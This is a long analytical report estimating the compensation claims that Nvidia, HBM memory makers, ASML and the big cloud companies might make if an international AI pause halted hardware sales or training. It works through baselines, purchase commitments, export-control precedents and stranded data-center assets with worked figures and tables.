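Using the forecast rather than the last four quarters as the baseline adds $253 billion to the claim. The choice of margin has a much smaller effect. With the last four quarters as the baseline, raising the margin from 67 to 75 percent adds $27 billion, increasing the lost profit from $224 billion to $251 billion.

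Whether there is a claim at all can also depend on the baseline. Suppose a run cap stopped Nvidia's growth but left its data center sales at $334 billion a year. Nvidia would have lost $356 billion of sales and $253 billion of profit relative to its forecast, but nothing relative to the last four quarters.

Nvidia has a decent argument for using its forecast, because it published the figure before any treaty talks and its recent short-term guidance has been too low. It beat its guidance of $78 billion, $91 billion and $108 billion for the first three quarters of fiscal 2027 by 5, 6 and 7 percent. But a company can base guidance for the next three months largely on orders it already has, while a forecast for a year that ends in January 2028 also depends on whether customers can find the money, electricity and buildings. Investors may also doubt the forecast, since Nvidia's shares fell by about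 40 percent in the month to 20 November.

Other governments' rules can also make a forecast outdated. Two days after Nvidia published its 75 percent figure, the United States began to require licenses for shipping advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan* (Second Order by TKN, 2026). That rule alone might have caused Nvidia to miss its forecast, and the parties to a pause would not want to pay for that shortfall.

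The forecast would be much harder to defend for a longer pause. If sales kept growing at 75 percent a year, Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2032 would be about $7 trillion, or roughly a fifth of the US economy today.

A supply shortage could make the sales lost to a run cap or a research halt smaller than the fall in demand. Fortune (2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts in August that supply was limiting growth to 70 percent and that demand was much greater. Suppose customers wanted $800 billion of data center products in fiscal 2028 and Nvidia could make only $690 billion. A pause that removed 10 percent of demand would leave $720 billion, and Nvidia would still sell everything it could make. A pause that removed 20 percent would leave $640 billion, so Nvidia would lose $50 billion of sales from a $160 billion fall in demand.

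Nobody outside Nvidia knows how large its unmet demand is, and Huang had an incentive to describe it as large. Customers who expect a shortage may also order more than they need. Still, Nvidia would be inconsistent if it told investors that it cannot meet demand and then claimed compensation for every canceled order.

### Commitments that remain when sales stop

The calculations so far assume that Nvidia can stop buying components when it stops selling accelerators, but it has committed to buying many of them in advance. Its August filing lists $279 billion of supply and capacity commitments as of 26 July, mainly for memory and manufacturing, up from $119 billion three months earlier. The total had risen to $390 billion by the end of October, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) and *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (Schilling).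 As of 5 December, Nvidia had not filed the quarterly report that would confirm the new figure.

Of the July total, Nvidia expected $92 billion to fall due by January 2027, $87 billion in fiscal 2028, $88 billion in fiscal 2029 and about $12 billion later. A pause that began in early 2027 would leave about $187 billion of the July commitments outstanding, plus most of whatever Nvidia has added since.

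These commitments can raise the loss above the lost gross profit. On its own forecast, Nvidia would spend about $185 billion on making its products in fiscal 2028. If a hardware halt stopped all of its sales, and it still had to pay the $87 billion and could not use or resell the components, it would save only $98 billion. It would then lose $643 billion, or 87 percent of the forgone sales. This equals the lost gross profit of $556 billion plus the $87 billion, so a claimant could count the purchases as an unavoidable cost or as a stranded asset, but not both.

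Nvidia would probably recover part of the money. According to the filing, it can cancel, reschedule or adjust some of the agreements before it places firm orders, though it may have to pay to do so. The filing does not give the share of agreements this covers. Memory makers could also switch some of their capacity to ordinary PC memory, which is currently expensive, and might then release Nvidia from part of its obligation.

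Some of the agreements may also not be binding. *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a post by Elon Musk saying that many of Nvidia's supply deals were "a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract". Musk offered no evidence. If he is right, suppliers would have trouble making Nvidia pay and would bear more of the loss themselves, which would change who had the claim but not the total.

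A pause could also trigger payments that Nvidia would otherwise never make:

- It has guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for data centers in Ohio that OpenAI plans to rent. It would have to pay if OpenAI defaulted, which a pause might make more likely. The guarantees start only as the buildings come into use, from fiscal 2029 onward.
- It has agreed to buy up to $36 billion of computing from smaller cloud companies if they cannot sell it to anyone else.

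Nvidia took on these obligations, and the risk that came with them, in order to sell more accelerators. A treaty fund could therefore reasonably refuse to cover them.

### The H20: accelerator sales that a government stopped

The United States has already halted sales of one Nvidia accelerator at short notice. Nvidia had designed the chip, the H20, for China to comply with earlier US export limits. On 9 April 2025, the US government told the company that it would need a license to sell the H20 there.

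Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and purchase commitments in the quarter that ended later that month. It later reported a gross margin of 60.8 percent for that quarter, compared with about 75 percent in early 2026. The company told investors that it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20s during the quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next one.

At a margin of 71 percent, losing $10.5 billion of sales would cost about $7.5 billion of profit. But Nvidia had already bought or ordered many of the components. If the $4.5 billion it wrote off was for chips it would have sold in those two quarters, it saved almost nothing by not selling them, so its loss was close to the full $10.5 billion. A sudden pause could have the same effect on a much larger scale. With six months' or a year's notice, chip companies could use up their stock and reduce their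 orders, which would probably reduce the compensable losses considerably.

Nvidia recovered little of this in 2025. It sold about $650 million of H20s to a customer outside China, which let it reverse $180 million of the write-off. That summer the US government agreed to license sales to China, but large orders did not follow. H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, according to VectorShift, which attributes the low figure to geopolitics and stronger Chinese competition.

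The estimated loss also depends heavily on the baseline. In the quarter when Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales, its total revenue rose from $44.1 billion to $46.7 billion because customers elsewhere bought more of its newer chips, so a comparison with the previous quarter would have shown no loss. Nvidia's estimate of $8 billion a quarter is equivalent to $32 billion a year, while Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. His figure assumes that Nvidia could sell China better chips than the H20, which US rules did not allow at the time.

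Over time it also became harder to say which government had caused the loss. The United States later licensed small sales of the H200, a more powerful chip, but China restricted purchases, and Nvidia wrote off another $0.4 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027. Sales then picked up, and Second Order by TKN reports that Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of data center chips from the same generation to China in the quarter to October 2026. A claims body would have to decide whether to deduct the profit on those shipments from a loss 18 months earlier. It would face the same question if a pause ended and customers returned to buy different products.

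Neither government compensated Nvidia. In August 2025, US officials said they expected 15 percent of the revenue from licensed H20 sales. Licensed H200s have to pass through the United States for inspection and incur a 25 percent tariff on entry, which Nvidia has been unable to pass on to its customers. AMD, which wrote off about $800 million in 2025 over its own chip for China, received no compensation either.

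### Which of these figures an auditor has checked

Most of the figures above are unaudited because they come from quarterly results, and US companies have only their annual accounts audited. Nvidia's last audited year ended on 25 January 2026, with revenue of $216 billion, less than a third of what it forecasts for fiscal 2028.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees listed companies, has also opened an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting. The inquiry is at an early stage and could end without charges, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia faces accounting probe amid deepening turmoil*. Press reports have not established exactly what the SEC is examining.

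On 4 December Nvidia notified the SEC that it could not file its report for the October quarter on time. It had found material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning flaws that could let a significant error through. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*, reports that senior managers had failed to disclose relationships as company policy required, and that investors can no longer rely on the opinion of Nvidia's auditor, PwC, on those controls. PwC's opinion on the accounts is separate. Nvidia has found no resulting errors in its past financial statements, according to Open Magazine's *Nvidia Delays Quarterly Filing as Huang Inquiry Uncovers Financial Control Weaknesses*.

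Where the chips went is the most important part of the investigation for compensation, because a company should not be compensated for sales it could not lawfully have made. ABC News' *Nvidia misses an SEC deadline for a quarterly report* (2026) reports that Nvidia is checking whether certain shipments in Taiwan complied with US export rules and whether it accounted for them properly. Customers headquartered in Taiwan provided $30.3 billion of the October quarter's revenue, though the review covers only some shipments. If some of Nvidia's chips reached China in breach of export rules, a claims body would have to remove those sales from the baseline.

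States that wanted to divide a compensation fund by country would need delivery records, because Nvidia's published accounts divide revenue by where the direct customer has its headquarters. That may not be where Nvidia ships the products or where anyone uses them. In the July quarter, customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $27 billion of revenue, but many of them are manufacturers that build servers for American companies.

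At a minimum, a claims body would need audited accounts for fiscal 2027, which Nvidia should publish in early 2027, with accelerators shown separately from networking equipment. It would also need the written supply contracts, their cancellation terms, and a list of firm customer orders from before the treaty talks began. An auditor could confirm all of these. An auditor could also test the assumptions behind a forecast of 75 percent growth, but could not confirm that the forecast sales would have happened. On the figures above, about half of the largest claim depends on those sales.

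## Forgone sales of memory and lithography tools in company accounts

A hardware halt would end most sales of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has little use outside AI accelerators. Memory makers could replace some of those sales with ordinary memory for PCs, phones and servers, which is currently scarce and made on the same production lines. ASML has no similar alternative for its lithography tools, because only chip factories use them and mostly buy new ones to expand.

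### What HBM earns

SK hynix, which has been the largest HBM supplier, had revenue of 104.6 trillion won (about $79 billion) and an operating margin of 80 percent in the quarter to September 2026, according to Nam (2026), *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*. A year earlier, its revenue was 24.4 trillion won and its margin 47 percent, according to DIGITIMES's *SK hynix Announces 3Q25 Financial Results*. Nvidia's operating margin was 67 percent in its latest quarter.

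Those figures cover all of the company's memory products. Samsung's accounts also combine HBM with other memory chips. Micron has occasionally been more specific. In September 2025 it said that its HBM sales had reached nearly $2 billion a quarter. A claims body would need separate HBM accounts from all three companies.

Until then, there are two rough ways to estimate the size of the market. Micron forecast in December 2025 that HBM sales would grow by about 40 percent a year from $35 billion in 2025, which gives $49 billion for 2026. Nvidia's accounts give a similar figure. Nvidia spent about $84 billion making data center products over the last four quarters. If HBM made up 63 percent of that, the share Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, Nvidia spent about $53 billion on it. That is probably too high for Nvidia alone, since part of the $84 billion went on networking equipment and complete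 systems, but it leaves out HBM bought by Google, AMD and others. An estimate of $50 billion seems reasonable for 2026. Sales in 2027 will probably be considerably higher, because SK hynix has already agreed higher prices.

A memory maker saves little by leaving a line idle. SK hynix had operating costs of 21.3 trillion won in the September quarter, of which 4.3 trillion was depreciation and amortization, the accounting charge for assets it had already bought. Even if it had avoided all its other costs, it would have saved only 16 cents per dollar of forgone sales. At that rate, $50 billion of lost HBM sales would mean at least $42 billion of lost profit, if the makers did nothing else with their factories.

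A run cap or a research halt might cost suppliers nothing at first. *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (董, 2026) reports that SK hynix said on its October earnings call that customers wanted more than twice as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could supply. If that is accurate, a pause could remove almost half of the demand before SK hynix had any unsold HBM. If customers are asking for more than they need, and true demand is only 30 percent above supply, a pause that removed 40 percent of that demand would cost SK hynix 22 percent of its HBM sales.

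There is some evidence that the shortage is real. SK hynix's managers said some customers were moving from stacks of 12 memory chips to stacks of eight so they could build more accelerators from a limited supply. A customer that was only padding its orders would have no reason to redesign its product.

### Switching lines to ordinary memory

HBM and ordinary working memory are both types of DRAM, the fast memory that a processor uses while it runs. Manufacturers make both kinds of chip on silicon wafers, but for HBM they also drill vertical connections through the chips, stack them and bond them to a base chip. HBM takes more wafers because its chips are larger and more of them fail. Micron has estimated that a given amount of HBM3E, the generation before the current HBM4, takes about three times as many wafers as the same amount of ordinary memory. By that estimate, a wafer switched from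 HBM3E to ordinary memory yields about three times as much memory.

At today's prices, a maker might even gain by switching from HBM to ordinary memory. HBM was still more profitable in October 2025, according to Alpha Spread's *SK Hynix Inc*. Ordinary memory prices have risen steeply since then, while makers had largely fixed their 2026 HBM prices in advance. SK hynix now expects its higher HBM prices for 2027 to narrow the profit gap between the two, which implies that ordinary memory is currently more profitable.

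Prices would fall if every maker switched at once, as they would probably want to in a hardware halt. How far depends on the elasticity of demand, ε, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent:

new price = old price × (new supply ÷ old supply)^(−1/ε)

Suppose memory makers process 100 wafers, 20 for HBM and 80 for ordinary memory, and earn $1 million from each wafer. Their revenue is $100 million, including $20 million from HBM. Moving all 20 HBM wafers to ordinary memory would raise the supply of ordinary memory by 25 percent.

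| Demand for ordinary memory | Fall in price | Revenue after switching | HBM revenue recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage absorbs all the extra supply | None | $100 million | 100 percent |
| ε = 2 | 11 percent | $89 million | 47 percent |
| ε = 1 | 20 percent | $80 million | None |
| ε = 0.5 | 36 percent | $64 million | None, and a further $16 million lost |

When ε is 1, buyers spend the same total on ordinary memory however much of it there is, so the makers as a group recover nothing by switching their HBM lines to it. They would do better to leave the lines idle and save some materials and electricity. But each company would want to switch. If a maker with a third of the market switched alone, it would lower the price by about 8 percent and recover just over 60 percent of its HBM revenue, while its rivals would bear most of the loss from the lower price.

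The memory industry's past suggests that demand is not very elastic in the short run. When sales of PCs and phones slumped in 2022 and 2023, memory prices collapsed, the makers cut production, and SK hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023. Memory is now in short supply, however. SK hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030 and PC and phone shipments to fall because memory is expensive and hard to get. Cheaper memory would bring back some PC and phone buyers.

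A hardware halt would also reduce demand for ordinary memory, because AI servers use a lot of it. Suppose it removed 10 percent of that demand while all the HBM lines switched. With ε equal to 1, the price would fall by 28 percent and the makers would lose $28 million, 40 percent more than their original HBM revenue. The full recovery in the table's top row therefore looks unlikely for a hardware halt lasting more than a few months. It is more plausible for a research halt, because fewer lines would switch and customers would keep building data centers.

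Switching also takes time. A DRAM wafer spends several months in the factory, and a half-finished HBM chip is of little use to a phone maker. If the makers lost a quarter's HBM sales before ordinary memory replaced them, they would lose about $12 billion in revenue. The stacking and bonding equipment would stand idle even after the switch. SK hynix is particularly exposed because it has been expanding its M15X factory to make HBM4, and the factory should reach full capacity by the end of 2026, according to 杨 (2026), *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*.

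Falling prices for ordinary memory could cost the makers more than the loss of HBM sales. If the price of everything SK hynix sells fell by 20 percent, it would lose about $16 billion a quarter, or $63 billion a year, which is more than the estimated sales of the whole HBM market. A treaty fund would have good reason to refuse claims for these price losses, because buyers of PCs, phones and servers would gain what the makers lost on their existing output, and because an 80 percent margin reflects a shortage that no company could expect to last indefinitely.

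### Contracts and deposits

SK hynix's long-term contracts would make some of its losses much easier to prove. It has signed agreements, usually for five years, with 14 large customers, covering more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. The agreements set a price range, and customers pay deposits. The company calls its DRAM and HBM capacity "effectively sold out" through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation, which a claims body should treat with more caution.

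Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted*, sees contracts replacing the industry's usual cycle of boom and bust, for now. If the contracts held during a pause, buyers would keep paying at least the minimum price for roughly half of the output, and revenue would fall less than the table shows. But memory buyers have often renegotiated long-term deals in past slumps, and they might argue that a treaty had made their purchases impossible.

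The deposits also affect who should claim for a loss. Suppose a customer cancels $1 billion of HBM after paying a $200 million deposit. If SK hynix keeps the deposit, its loss is $200 million smaller and the customer's is $200 million larger, so only the customer should claim for that amount. Nvidia's purchase commitments create the same risk of double counting on a larger scale, since either Nvidia pays for memory it cannot use or the memory maker loses the sale.

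### ASML's sales and order book

ASML had sales of €11.7 billion in the quarter to September 2026, with a gross margin of 57.5 percent, and expects sales of €44 billion to €45 billion for the year, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). That forecast is about $50 billion, less than half of Nvidia's sales in its latest quarter. In 2025 ASML had sales of €32.7 billion and net income of €9.6 billion.

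About €12 billion of ASML's 2026 sales will come from servicing and upgrading machines that customers already own, if the fourth quarter matches the forecast in 金融界's *阿斯麦三季度净销售额116.62亿欧元创新高，连续第三个季度上调全年营收展望* (2026). The remaining €32 billion or so will come mostly from new tools. A pause would put sales of new tools at much greater risk, since factories would keep running and still need maintenance.

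According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Rekordot döntött az ASML 2026 harmadik negyedévében* (2026), ASML sold 17 EUV tools in the September quarter, and its EUV revenue could grow by 45 percent this year. That would raise EUV revenue from about €11.6 billion in 2025 to nearly €17 billion, or more than a third of total sales. In July, ASML (2026) put its 2026 capacity for standard EUV tools at around 65, which implies an average price of roughly €250 million per tool, including a few of the more expensive High-NA machines, which print finer patterns. ASML also makes about 130 immersion tools a year, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and cost much less.

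ASML (2026) reported a backlog of €38.8 billion at the end of 2025, consisting of orders that customers had authorized in writing and ASML had not yet recorded as sales. It equaled about 14 months of new tool sales at this year's rate. EUV tools made up €25.5 billion of it, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q4 2025 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript*, and memory makers had placed 40 percent of the orders, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. ASML stopped publishing its quarterly orders in 2026, so the next backlog figure should come with its annual results in January.

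ASML does not disclose the promised delivery dates for the tools in its backlog. A claims body would need those dates to distinguish an order due in month three of a one-year pause from one due two years after it ends. Some customers have asked about ordering for 2029 and 2030. Nordqvist (2026), in *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, points out that interest in a future order is not a sale, and that customers can still change their forecasts before ASML delivers. The written backlog is the best starting point for a claim, which should probably exclude these inquiries.

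ASML attributes its customers' rising forecasts mainly to how much AI investment they expect and how long they expect it to last. It has not said what percentage of its sales depends on AI, and may not be able to, because a factory can use the same tool to make accelerators and phone processors.

ASML's own sales forecasts have also changed quickly. In January 2026 the company expected €34 billion to €39 billion for the year, and by October the midpoint had risen by €8 billion. If negotiators used the October forecast as the baseline instead of the January one, ASML's forgone sales would rise by the same amount, which is more than a fifth of the original midpoint.

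Other toolmakers would also have claims. Applied Materials and Lam Research in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan sell machines that deposit and etch layers of material on wafers, and the American company KLA sells inspection equipment. Japan would probably join the states asking for compensation because of Tokyo Electron's lost sales. ASML's suppliers might also claim, especially the German company Zeiss, which makes the optics for ASML's machines, though their lost sales would overlap with ASML's.

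### Why tool orders fall further than chip sales

A chip factory uses the same tools for many years and needs more of them to make more chips, so tool orders depend much more on how fast chip output is growing than on its current level.

Suppose the world's factories can make 100 units of chips a year and demand grows by 30 percent. The factories need tools to make another 30 units. If a pause cuts growth to 10 percent, they need tools for only 10 more, and tool orders fall by two thirds. Chipmakers sell 110 units instead of 130, which is 15 percent less than they would have sold but still more than the original 100. For a pause to have this effect, AI would have to account for two thirds of the growth in chip demand.

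Replacement and upgrades change the result somewhat:

| Assumption | Orders at 30 percent growth | Orders at 10 percent growth | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories buy tools only to grow | 30 | 10 | 67 percent |
| They also replace 5 percent of their tools each year | 35 | 15 | 57 percent |
| Upgrades raise existing tools' output by 5 percent a year | 25 | 5 | 80 percent |

A two-thirds fall in ASML's new tool sales this year would remove about €21.5 billion. Service and upgrades would continue, so total sales would fall by a little under half. At a gross margin of 57 percent, the lost profit would be around €12 billion ($14 billion) a year. ASML would lose more than most companies relative to its size, but its claim would still be small next to the $237 billion that Nvidia would lose in a one-year hardware halt, based on Nvidia's last four quarters.

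ASML's orders vary widely even without a pause. ASML (2024) reported €2.6 billion of new orders for the third quarter of 2024, and orders reached €13.2 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025. Sales in the same two quarters were €7.5 billion and €9.7 billion. The backlog smooths out such swings for a while, so in a short pause ASML could keep delivering earlier orders if customers still wanted the tools and the treaty allowed them to take delivery.

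In a hardware halt, tool orders could fall well below the level in the example. SK hynix expects the DRAM market to grow by about 25 percent in volume in 2027. On the assumptions above, switching every HBM line to ordinary memory would raise the supply of ordinary memory by roughly the same percentage, so memory makers could meet about a year of growth without buying new tools. TSMC could similarly move some of its advanced lines from accelerators to phone and PC processors. Switching more lines would reduce chipmakers' losses further, but it would also reduce their need for new tools and therefore ASML's sales.

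ASML also plans to raise its EUV capacity by 30 percent in 2027 and is considering a further increase of more than 30 percent in 2028. It began building a second large campus in Eindhoven in September, according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). A half-built campus would be a stranded asset if the additional orders never came. After a short pause, ASML might still use the campus and could then claim only for the delay.

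### ASML's restricted sales to China

Governments have already blocked some of ASML's sales. The Dutch government, under pressure from the United States, has never let it ship EUV tools to China. Since 2023 ASML has also needed licenses to sell its more advanced immersion tools there. In January 2024 it expected the newer rules to affect 10 to 15 percent of its sales in China, or roughly €0.6 billion to €1 billion a year based on its 2023 sales of new systems there.

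That loss is difficult to find in the accounts. ASML's sales to China rose to about €10 billion in 2024, more than a third of its total, partly because Chinese factories were buying what they could before the rules tightened further. According to TipRanks, the company warned in October 2025 that Chinese sales would fall significantly in 2026, but said it did not expect total sales to fall. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the company now expects China to provide about 20 percent of its 2026 sales, or about €9 billion. That would be about €1 billion less than in 2024, while total sales would be €16 billion higher.

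Other buyers replaced China because ASML could not make enough tools for everybody. If Chinese companies had been allowed to buy a fifth of this year's EUV tools, they would have bought 13 machines worth over €3 billion. But ASML would have had 13 fewer to sell in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so the ban has probably cost it very little this year. It may have cost more in earlier years, when EUV demand was weaker.

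ASML received no compensation from either government, just as Nvidia received none for the H20. Unlike the China restrictions, a global pause would also weaken demand from ASML's other buyers, which were expanding largely because of AI. ASML therefore could not rely on them to take the machines that its AI customers no longer wanted.

Restrictions can also create competitors. ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argued in October that a proposed US law, the MATCH Act, would speed up China's development of its own lithography tools. His argument is plausible, though he has an interest in opposing the law. If a long hardware halt stopped ASML from supplying China while Chinese engineers kept working, ASML could permanently lose customers, and that loss would not appear in its accounts until years after the pause ended.

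### Delayed orders and lost orders

A customer that still wants its tool after a pause has delayed the sale, and the loss is much smaller than the price. Take an EUV tool that sells for €250 million and earns ASML a gross profit of €142.5 million. If the customer cancels before ASML starts work and never returns, ASML loses the €142.5 million. If it takes the tool two years late, ASML receives the same profit later. At an interest rate of 8 percent a year, the delay costs

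€142.5 million × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.08²) = €20 million

If ASML also spends €10 million on skilled workers who have too little to do, its total loss is €30 million, about a fifth of the lost profit and an eighth of the price. If ASML had already built the machine when the pause began, the interest would apply to the whole €250 million, because ASML would have spent the production cost and received nothing. The delay would then cost about €46 million, including the idle labor. Advance notice of a pause would save ASML much of this extra loss, as it would for Nvidia.

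A €21.5 billion fall in ASML's company-wide tool sales in one year would cost it about €12 billion of profit if customers canceled their orders. If every order instead arrived two years late, the cost would be less than €2 billion in interest, plus the cost of idle labor. The true loss would be between these figures, and a five-year pause would move it toward the higher one, because interest alone would take almost a third of the profit on a delayed tool and ASML could hardly keep paying idle assembly workers for that long.

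Even after a short pause, some delayed orders would be smaller than the originals. ASML plans to launch an EUV tool in 2027 that processes 260 wafers an hour, compared with about 230 for the older model. A chipmaker that had planned to buy 100 of the older machines could get the same output from 88 or 89 of the newer ones, though ASML would probably charge more for each.

Limited manufacturing capacity at ASML could also turn delayed sales into lost ones. Suppose ASML can make 85 EUV tools a year and has buyers for all of them both before and after a one-year pause. When the pause ends, the buyers of the 85 delayed tools return, but ASML can still make only 85 that year, so other buyers have to wait. Unless ASML kept building during the pause or expanded capacity afterward, it would lose a year of output even if no customer canceled. The best protection would be to let ASML build and store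 tools during the pause, which a hardware halt would not forbid.

Memory makers would benefit much less from customers coming back than toolmakers would. HBM4 started shipping in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and SK hynix expects it to outsell the previous generation by the fourth. An accelerator designed after a two-year pause would probably need a newer kind of HBM, so stacks stored since the start of the pause would be worth little. It therefore makes sense to treat a large share of missed tool sales as delayed, but most missed HBM sales as lost, less whatever the makers earn from ordinary memory.

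## Data-center spending that a pause would strand

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026 on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers (capital expenditure). A pause would cost them only a fraction of that, because they would keep any money they had not yet spent or promised and could use many of their existing data centers to serve customers.

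### Why the investment totals differ

In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Fitzgerald puts the four companies' third-quarter spending at over $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. They had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so they would need to spend roughly $200 billion more by December to meet their guidance.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | 2026 guidance in January | 2026 guidance in October |
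|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | About $45 billion (the remainder) | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |

The midpoint of the total rose from about $645 billion in January to $730 billion in October, so the baseline depends on which month's forecast the negotiators choose, as it does for Nvidia and ASML.

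Other published totals differ, partly because they cover different companies. The research firm TrendForce counts nine, adding Oracle and the Chinese companies ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. It expects them to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives about $670 billion for the biggest American technology companies and almost $1 trillion worldwide.

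Capex totals also depend on how leases are counted. A finance lease lets a company use equipment now and pay for it over several years, much as if it had bought the equipment on credit. One analyst might count the full value when the lease begins, and another only the payments made that year. Meta's capex includes payments of lease principal (EconoTimes, *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending*, 2026). Amazon's guidance covers only cash capex, while Fitzgerald's quarterly figure for Amazon appears to include finance leases as well.

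Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, of the company's third-quarter capex. The other 35 percent went to the rest of Amazon, including its warehouses and delivery network. If that split holds for the whole year, excluding the non-AWS share would lower the four companies' total from $730 billion to about $650 billion. That total still overstates AI spending, because cloud companies also buy servers for ordinary websites and databases.

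A claims body should therefore start from each company's own filings and add up the figures itself. Executives sign those filings, and the notes explain what each figure includes, whereas an analyst's total usually combines different definitions. Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its audited figures would need adjusting to match the other three companies' figures. None of the companies has published a number for 2027. Amazon has said it will spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, but these statements are too vague to support a claim.

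### Money spent, promised and planned

A pause could strand only assets that companies have already bought. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies have spent over $2 trillion on capex in their lifetimes, but many of the older machines have worn out and have no book value left, so recent purchases matter most. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter and recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation. The book value of its property and equipment therefore grew by about $43 billion in three months.

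Alphabet has promised to spend far more than this. At the end of September it had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of other obligations, mainly leases that had not yet begun. Together they equal more than five years of capex at the 2026 rate. The purchase commitments had grown by $113 billion in one quarter, from $811 billion at the end of June (Chang 2026, *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion*).

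Alphabet's spending commitments are a poor measure of what a pause would cost. They cover electricity and video rights as well as chips and servers (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). A pause on AI training would not affect the video rights, and Alphabet would still need much of the electricity to serve its users. The payments also extend past 2031, so many of them would fall due after a two-year pause had ended.

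A purchase commitment causes a loss only if the buyer has to pay more than the goods are worth to it. Suppose Alphabet had agreed to buy $10 billion of servers that would be worth only $6 billion to it during a pause. It would lose $4 billion by going through with the purchase. If the contract let it cancel for a $1 billion fee, it could limit its loss to $1 billion. A claims body should assume that the buyer takes the cheaper option, and should deduct any cancellation fee from the supplier's claim.

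Alphabet's customers had also made commitments, giving it a revenue backlog of $567.7 billion in sales contracted but not yet delivered. If those customers still had to pay during a pause, Alphabet would have a use for many of the servers it had promised to buy. But some customers, especially AI developers that depend on investors, might not be able to pay. Google also owns a minority share of one of these customers, the joint venture Crux AI, whose contract accounts for $16.8 billion of the backlog.

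Other investors could lose money on data centers that do not appear in a hyperscaler's capex. Meta has committed to fund 20 percent of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which have a combined expected cost of $41 billion, and will lease them once they open in 2028 and 2029. Its partners must fund the other $33 billion or so. Alphabet has given $98.5 billion of guarantees and backstops for other companies' data centers and power equipment, and would have to pay if the tenants defaulted. In both cases, the building's owner and the company leasing it or guaranteeing the lease might seek compensation for the same lost rent.

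If a pause prevents a company from making a planned purchase, the company keeps the money. For example, if a hardware halt stopped Alphabet from buying $100 billion of servers it had not yet ordered, it would still have the $100 billion. The chip and memory makers would lose the sales, but those losses belong in their own claims.

Alphabet could claim at most the profit it expected to make on the servers after covering their cost, including a normal return on the money. It would lose $15 billion if it expected the servers to bring in income with a present value of $115 billion, and nothing if it expected only $100 billion. The roughly $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend in 2027 is therefore almost entirely irrelevant to their own claims, unless they sign contracts for it before a pause begins.

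### A $100 billion site in a two-year pause

For assets that a company already owns, the loss is

stranded value = remaining book value − value in the next best use

Remaining book value is the purchase price minus depreciation so far. An auditor can check this figure, but a buyer might pay more or less for the asset.

Alphabet's spending is a reasonable guide to how the cost of a large AI site breaks down. About 65 percent of its third-quarter spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The other 35 percent went on data centers, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Suppose a company finishes a $100 billion site with the same split, intended only for training, on the day a two-year pause starts. Suppose also that the buildings have an average life of 20 years and that training resumes when the pause ends.

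Servers worth $65 billion, depreciated evenly over six years, lose $10.8 billion of book value each year. Buildings worth $35 billion, depreciated over 20 years, lose $1.75 billion. After two years, the site's book value falls from $100 billion to $74.8 billion. If its next best use is to stand idle until training resumes, the stranded value is the $25.2 billion of depreciation. If serving customers recovers half of that depreciation, the stranded value falls to $12.6 billion.

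| Reuse during the pause | Servers last six years | Servers last four years |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25.2 billion | $36.0 billion |
| Half | $12.6 billion | $18.0 billion |
| Full | $0 | $0 |

The right-hand column uses the four-year replacement cycle that Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume. The loss depends much more on how long servers last than on how long buildings last. With six-year servers and no reuse, shortening the buildings' life from 40 years to seven raises the loss only from $23 billion to $32 billion.

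In the worst case, the servers stand idle for two years and are then too outdated to be worth using. The company would lose the full $65 billion it had paid for them, bringing its total loss to $68.5 billion. That seems unlikely after a hardware halt, because nobody could have bought newer chips in the meantime. It is more plausible after a research halt during which Nvidia kept releasing better chips.

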